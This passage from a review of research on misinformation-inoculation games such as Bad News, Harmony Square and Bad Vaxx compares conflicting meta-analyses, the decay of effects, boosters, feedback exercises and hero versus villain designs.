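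Seabrooke and colleagues suggest reasons why Bad News might not make players better at telling true news from false. The game spends nearly all its time on misinformation and hardly any on what trustworthy news looks like, and some of the techniques it teaches also appear in reputable newspapers. It also teaches explicit rules, whereas people seem to judge headlines largely by feel. In another experiment from the group, participants said they were guessing or using intuition for most headlines, yet they did better than chance. Practice with many examples and immediate feedback might therefore work better than a list of techniques.

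### The reply from the inoculation researchers

In October 2025 the other side responded with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Van der Linden was one of its five authors. It found that inoculation improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news and did not increase response bias. It reported this for both games and videos, so the videos alone cannot explain the result.

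This is a serious answer because it uses the theory the critics had recommended and covers more than twice as many experiments as the Southampton re-analysis. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford also praises its open data, open code and preregistration. (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham shared their data and code but had not preregistered their analysis.) Stafford describes its main graph as showing that the ROC curve for inoculated participants bends further towards the ideal corner than the control group's along its whole length, which would mean that trusting and suspicious people alike had become better at telling true from false.

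Stafford moved towards believing that inoculation works, but had reservations because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false posts that are unrealistically easy to spot once someone knows the signs, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. He therefore would not give them 33 times the weight of one contrary study from elsewhere, though he stresses that he knows of no such flaw. The same reservation applies to the Southampton re-analysis, which also used the designers' data. It applies less to the experiments by Graham and by Seabrooke and colleagues, which other people ran, though Seabrooke and colleagues set out to test a claim they already doubted.

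In *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants and concluded that inoculation makes people better at telling credible posts from misinformation. Only 12 of the 42 studies measured this ability, and most tested people straight after the treatment. Seabrooke and colleagues found that in the studies this analysis shares with the Southampton one, too, inoculation had mostly lowered trust in real news.

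A preprint that pooled the individual answers of 30,530 people in 30 experiments reached the opposite conclusion, that neither inoculation nor media literacy training made people better at telling true from false. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, including pairs that no experiment has tested against each other. Inoculation was only one of those treatments, so the finding about it rests on only some of the participants, and it is weaker evidence still about the three games.

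### Why the syntheses disagree

The two analyses reach different results partly because they cover different studies. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham searched for studies in March 2022 and used 13 sets of results, all from Bad News, Go Viral! or their comparison groups. Simchon and colleagues had three more years of experiments and included videos. Some later game experiments added feedback exercises, which slightly improved players' ability to tell true from false. Any of these that Simchon and colleagues included would have raised their average for games.

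The two analyses also used different statistics. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated the area under the ROC curve for each person and then averaged these areas. With two or three true posts per person, the areas are noisy, which can hide a small improvement. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the overall effect and the variation within the data together. It can detect a small effect that separate tests of each experiment would miss. This could explain why only one analysis found a gain. It does not so easily explain why the rise in distrust disappeared, since that was the clearest result in the earlier data.

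The researchers also sometimes differ on what counts as a correct answer. Simchon and colleagues write of telling "credible from manipulative content", while their critics ask whether people can tell true from false. The answers to these questions match only if false posts use the manipulation techniques the games teach and true posts do not. Many of the designers' tests used false posts written or chosen to show a technique, so players who have learned the techniques will score better at separating true from false, even if they would be no better at spotting a calmly worded lie.

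The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes five experiments in which an inoculation video about emotional language helped people recognise emotional manipulation but not distinguish true from false content. People did better at distinguishing true from false when a prompt to think about accuracy came before the video. These experiments did not involve a game, but the Bad News survey with headlines that used none of the game's techniques also suggests that the two abilities are separate. A harder and fairer test would mix accurate posts that use emotional language with false ones that use no manipulation technique.

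Researchers still disagree about whether the games make players better at telling true news from false or risk making them sceptical of all news, according to *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review that cites both Seabrooke and Simchon. A project that Pfander sets out in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* may narrow the disagreement. It would collect the raw data from studies of many kinds of intervention, put them in a common format and measure d′ and c the same way in all of them.

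## How long does the effect last, and which changes to the games help?

Researchers have usually tested players within minutes of the game ending. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, a 2021 paper led by Maertens, reports three experiments that followed players for longer. In each, people played Bad News or Tetris and rated headlines, some of which used a manipulation technique.

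In the first experiment, the researchers tested 151 people after one, five and thirteen weeks, according to 1Cademy's *Design of Experiment 1 Testing Longitudinal Effects of Inoculation Interventions*, a page of study notes. The effect of Bad News held steady for three months. In the second experiment, with 194 people, they left out the regular tests, and the effect shrank over two months until it was no longer significant.

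People's memory of their earlier answers could have distorted the results of the repeated tests, but a third experiment, with 170 people, found no sign of this. It also found that the mix of true and false headlines did not explain the result. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) object in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment* that the proportions in the headline sets it compared were too different to settle this, particularly for true news.

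A more likely explanation is that rating posts is itself practice. Someone who judges a dozen posts right after learning about impersonation goes over the lesson again. Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, tested this with a video and a game, in experiments with 503 and 673 people. The effects faded quickly unless people rated posts straight afterwards, which strengthened their memory of the lessons.

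Someone who plays at home gets no such test, so the three-month result is weak evidence about ordinary players. The same problem affects the evidence on Go Viral!. Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, point out that the game's effect was still significant after a week, while the effect of the UNESCO infographics was not. But those players had also rated posts immediately after the game. Abed, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games*, a review of 54 games, give the three-month figure for Bad News without mentioning the repeated tests.

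### A five-minute booster

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, avoided the problem by testing each group of Bad News players only once after the game. One group rated posts immediately, another after about nine days and a third after about 29 days. A fourth group played a booster around the tenth day and rated posts about a month after the original game. The booster, built with DROG, was a five-minute version of Bad News in which players choose three techniques to review and use them in a new chapter.

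Straight after play, the game had a large effect on ratings of misinformation (d = 0.78). Nine days later, the estimated effect was 0.24, with a margin of error from about zero to 0.50, which was not significant. After 29 days, ratings did not differ significantly between people who had played once, people who had also played the booster and people who had not played (p = .073).

These results don't show that the effect had vanished. The researchers recruited 1,350 Americans but could use data from only 674, mostly because people dropped out, and the groups averaged 135 people instead of the planned 220. The study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, about two thirds of the initial effect seems to have disappeared within nine days.

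The booster did improve memory. Players who had it scored about half a standard deviation higher on a quiz about the original game than those who had played only once (d = 0.54). Maertens and colleagues list it among the boosters that "were shown to be effective", but it was shown to improve only quiz scores, not ratings. The researchers also tested a text about climate change and, in three further experiments, videos about emotional language. The effects of the text and of the video in the last experiment were still detectable after about a month, and reminders of the content helped people remember it.

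Maertens and colleagues also asked why the effect fades. If inoculation works by making people feel threatened, they might lose their motivation to resist misinformation, or they might simply forget what they learned. In the Bad News experiment, players who remembered more of the game rated misinformation as less reliable. Motivation had no significant direct link to the ratings, though more motivated players remembered more. The booster improved memory but didn't change motivation. The researchers also report that the effects of the text, the game and the videos faded much as memories ordinarily do, fastest at the start. They therefore attribute the decay mainly to forgetting.

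The evidence favours that account, but the evidence from Bad News is incomplete. The link between memory and ratings is partly a correlation, and attentive people may do well on both. In the booster, which was a more direct test, better memory did not lead to significantly better ratings.

According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee thought the vaccine comparison was unfair because the effects were so short-lived. The referee pointed out that childhood vaccinations work for years or decades, and proposed calling the method "providing information" or "gaming" instead. The researchers replied that the analogy describes the procedure, not the outcome, and that memory researchers call anything beyond a few seconds "long-term". They kept the terms "inoculation" and "long-term" but added a warning that psychological inoculation protects less than a vaccine and wears off sooner.

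### Feedback after the game

If practice makes the effect last, designers can build practice into the game. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) tried this in six experiments, reported in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. Another reason for trying it was that, in the 2021 experiments, ratings after the game had varied twice as much among Bad News players as among the control group, which suggested that the game helped some people and did little for others.

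In their first experiment, 191 people played Bad News and then rated 12 new posts. Half of them also named the technique in each post and learned after each answer whether they were right. A week later, everyone rated the posts they had seen before the game. Among people who got no feedback, ratings of misinformation had fallen by 0.14 standard deviations and ratings of true posts had hardly changed. Feedback lowered ratings of misinformation by a further 0.56 standard deviations and raised those of true posts by 1.03. Feedback also made the players' ratings more alike.

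The second experiment, with 312 people in Britain, compared three kinds of feedback. Telling players whether they were right worked well for both true and false posts. Also asking them to name the technique worked less well, and did not clearly improve their ratings of misinformation. This is awkward for games built around techniques, and Leder and colleagues suspect that players concentrated on guessing the technique instead of judging the post. The largest gains came from showing players the ideal answer, a 1 for every false post and a 7 for every true one. The researchers chose not to put this version in the games because it rewards black-and-white thinking.

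They then added short exercises to the public versions of Harmony Square and Bad News, in which players judged four or five headlines and got a comment on each answer. Players who called a genuine headline misleading were told that "sometimes a headline is just a headline". The table shows how much average reliability ratings changed from before the game to after it, in points on the seven-point scale. The last column shows how much the gap between ratings of true posts and misinformation grew.

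| Game and test posts | Players | Misinformation | True posts | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square alone | 257 | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| Harmony Square with feedback | 302 | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| Bad News alone | 960 | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| Bad News with feedback, same posts | 930 | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |
| Bad News with feedback, headlines from a standard test | 419 | −0.18 | +0.19 | +0.37 |
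| Bad News with feedback, the Harmony Square posts | 882 | −0.16 | +0.36 | +0.51 |

Without feedback, Harmony Square players lost almost as much trust in true posts as in misinformation. With feedback, players of both games trusted true posts more than before, but their trust in misinformation fell less than it did without feedback. The feedback exercise therefore seems to work mostly by undoing the distrust that the game creates.

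The gains look smaller when measured by the area under the ROC curve. Discrimination rose by d = 0.39 in Harmony Square, but by only 0.06 and 0.19 in two of the Bad News surveys. The change was not significant in the one of those two that used the standard test. Leder and colleagues conclude that feedback substantially improves the games, but Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gains in Bad News negligible.

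They disagree partly because the two measures capture different things. A player who rates every true post 5 and every false post 2 already tells them apart perfectly. If feedback raises the ratings of the true posts to 6, the gap grows by a point but the area under the curve stays at its maximum. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore be greater confidence in posts that players had already judged correctly. For Bad News, the critics' description seems more accurate. The Harmony Square gain is too large to dismiss in this way, but it comes from one survey in which the researchers could not assign players at random. The players without feedback took part in the weeks around the 2022 midterm elections, and those with feedback took part afterwards.

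By 2024 the designers had added feedback exercises to all three games. The earlier trials, and most of the criticism of those trials, therefore concern older versions of the games.

### Practice on headlines without the game

Leder and colleagues did not test feedback on its own, so the game may have contributed little to the improvement. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues had already tried practice without a lesson on techniques, in the same experiment with 282 Americans that found no benefit from Bad News. People learn to tell bird species or painters apart by sorting many examples and hearing whether they were right, often without being able to state a rule. The Southampton researchers hoped the same method would work for news.

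Participants were assigned to four groups. One sorted 42 real headlines, half of them false, and got immediate feedback. A second did the same task with badges, a progress bar and brighter colours. The third played Bad News, and the fourth had no training. All four groups then rated 36 new headlines. The average area under the curve, a measure of how well participants told true headlines from false ones, was .81 for the practice task with badges and .79 for each of the other three groups. The data were nearly 40 times as likely if training made no difference as if it did.

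People even got worse during the practice, though the last block of headlines may just have been harder, since the researchers always showed the three blocks in the same order. In one faint sign of promise, both practice groups rated false headlines about 0.15 points lower than untrained people did, while Bad News players rated them the same as untrained people. The differences between the practice groups and Bad News players were only marginally significant.

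This result is hard to reconcile with the success of four or five headlines at the end of Harmony Square. The choice of posts may explain the difference. The feedback in Harmony Square reminds players of techniques that many of the designers' test posts use. The Southampton team took its false practice headlines from fact-checking websites without regard to technique, so the headlines may have had too little in common for anyone to learn a pattern.

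Leder and colleagues defend the game on other grounds, arguing that people play Bad News voluntarily, whereas few would choose to do a plain headline exercise. The Southampton study offers some evidence against this, because 69% of the people who did the plain exercise said they would do it again, compared with 56% of Bad News players and 43% of those who had the version with badges. However, all of them were paid volunteers, and saying yes didn't commit them to anything.

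### Does the player have to be the villain?

The designers had a theoretical reason to expect the villain role to help, since players who feel uneasy about what they are doing might become more motivated to resist manipulation. They tested the idea with Bad Vaxx, a 15-minute game about vaccine misinformation. Each of its four characters represents one manipulation technique. Ann McDotal tells emotional stories, Dr. Forge is a fake expert, Ali Natural claims that natural things are better, and Mystic Mac spreads conspiracy theories. The player joins them as an apprentice in one version and tries to defeat them in the other.

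Appel and colleagues ran three randomised trials with 2,326 Americans, comparing people who played as heroes or villains with a control group. With the trials pooled, both heroes and villains rated manipulative posts as more manipulative than the control group did, by similar amounts (d = 0.33 for heroes and 0.29 for villains). In the third trial, both groups of players identified the technique in a post 53% of the time, against 47% in the control group. The heroes did better than the villains at separating manipulative posts from ordinary ones (0.31 against 0.16) and at choosing which to share (0.34 against 0.11).

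The evidence that the hero version works better is weaker than these averages suggest. In direct comparisons, the two versions did not differ significantly in any single trial in how well players told manipulative posts from ordinary ones. The difference in sharing choices was significant in two of the three trials. In the largest trial, people who played the villain also rated ordinary posts as more manipulative than people who played the hero did. The researchers wrote the hero version first and adapted the villain version from it, so the hero version may simply have been clearer.

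The Bad Vaxx result means that the villain role is probably unnecessary in the three older games. Players who resisted misinformation learned the techniques as well as those who played the villain, and they may have been less suspicious of ordinary posts afterwards. The result doesn't show how well a heroic version of Bad News would work, but such a game would not be unusual. Abed and colleagues count 17 games in which the player resists misinformation and seven in which the player is a deliberate villain.

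### Sharing and real behaviour

The harm from misinformation depends on what people do with it, and the trials provide little evidence about that. In the Harmony Square trial, players said they were slightly less likely to forward manipulative posts. Bad Vaxx players who played the hero also said they would share less misinformation (d = 0.13), but their choices improved mostly because they became more willing to share ordinary posts (d = 0.21). Appel and colleagues warn that the scale may explain this difference, because most people already say they would not share misinformation, which leaves little room for their answers to fall.

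These trials recorded what people said they would share, not what they posted. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that intentions and behaviour do not always match. Some indirect evidence links headline ratings with behaviour. Leder and colleagues cite British research in which COVID-19 vaccine uptake was lower in regions where people were more susceptible to fake news, but was not linked to belief in real news. They argue from this that losing some trust in true headlines may matter less than critics fear. But the ability to tell real news from fake did not significantly predict uptake either, and a comparison of regions cannot show that changing someone's ratings would change whether they get vaccinated.

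Behavioural evidence is often lacking in this field. Of the 54 games that Abed and colleagues reviewed, 30 had a published study, and researchers had measured learning quantitatively for 17 of those. Half of the online studies and a third of the classroom studies were randomised trials. The studies usually measured players' ability to tell true from false information. Most reported an improvement, but their measures differed so much that the results are hard to compare. Some relied on players' own sense of what they had learned, which can mislead. In one study, players felt they had improved when their scores had not.

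The reviewers also question whether rating headlines measures the skills people need on current platforms. Only five of the games included video, and only three dealt with deepfakes or generative AI. Someone who has learned to spot an angry headline in Bad News may not recognise the same technique in a short video, and a test of written posts would not detect this.
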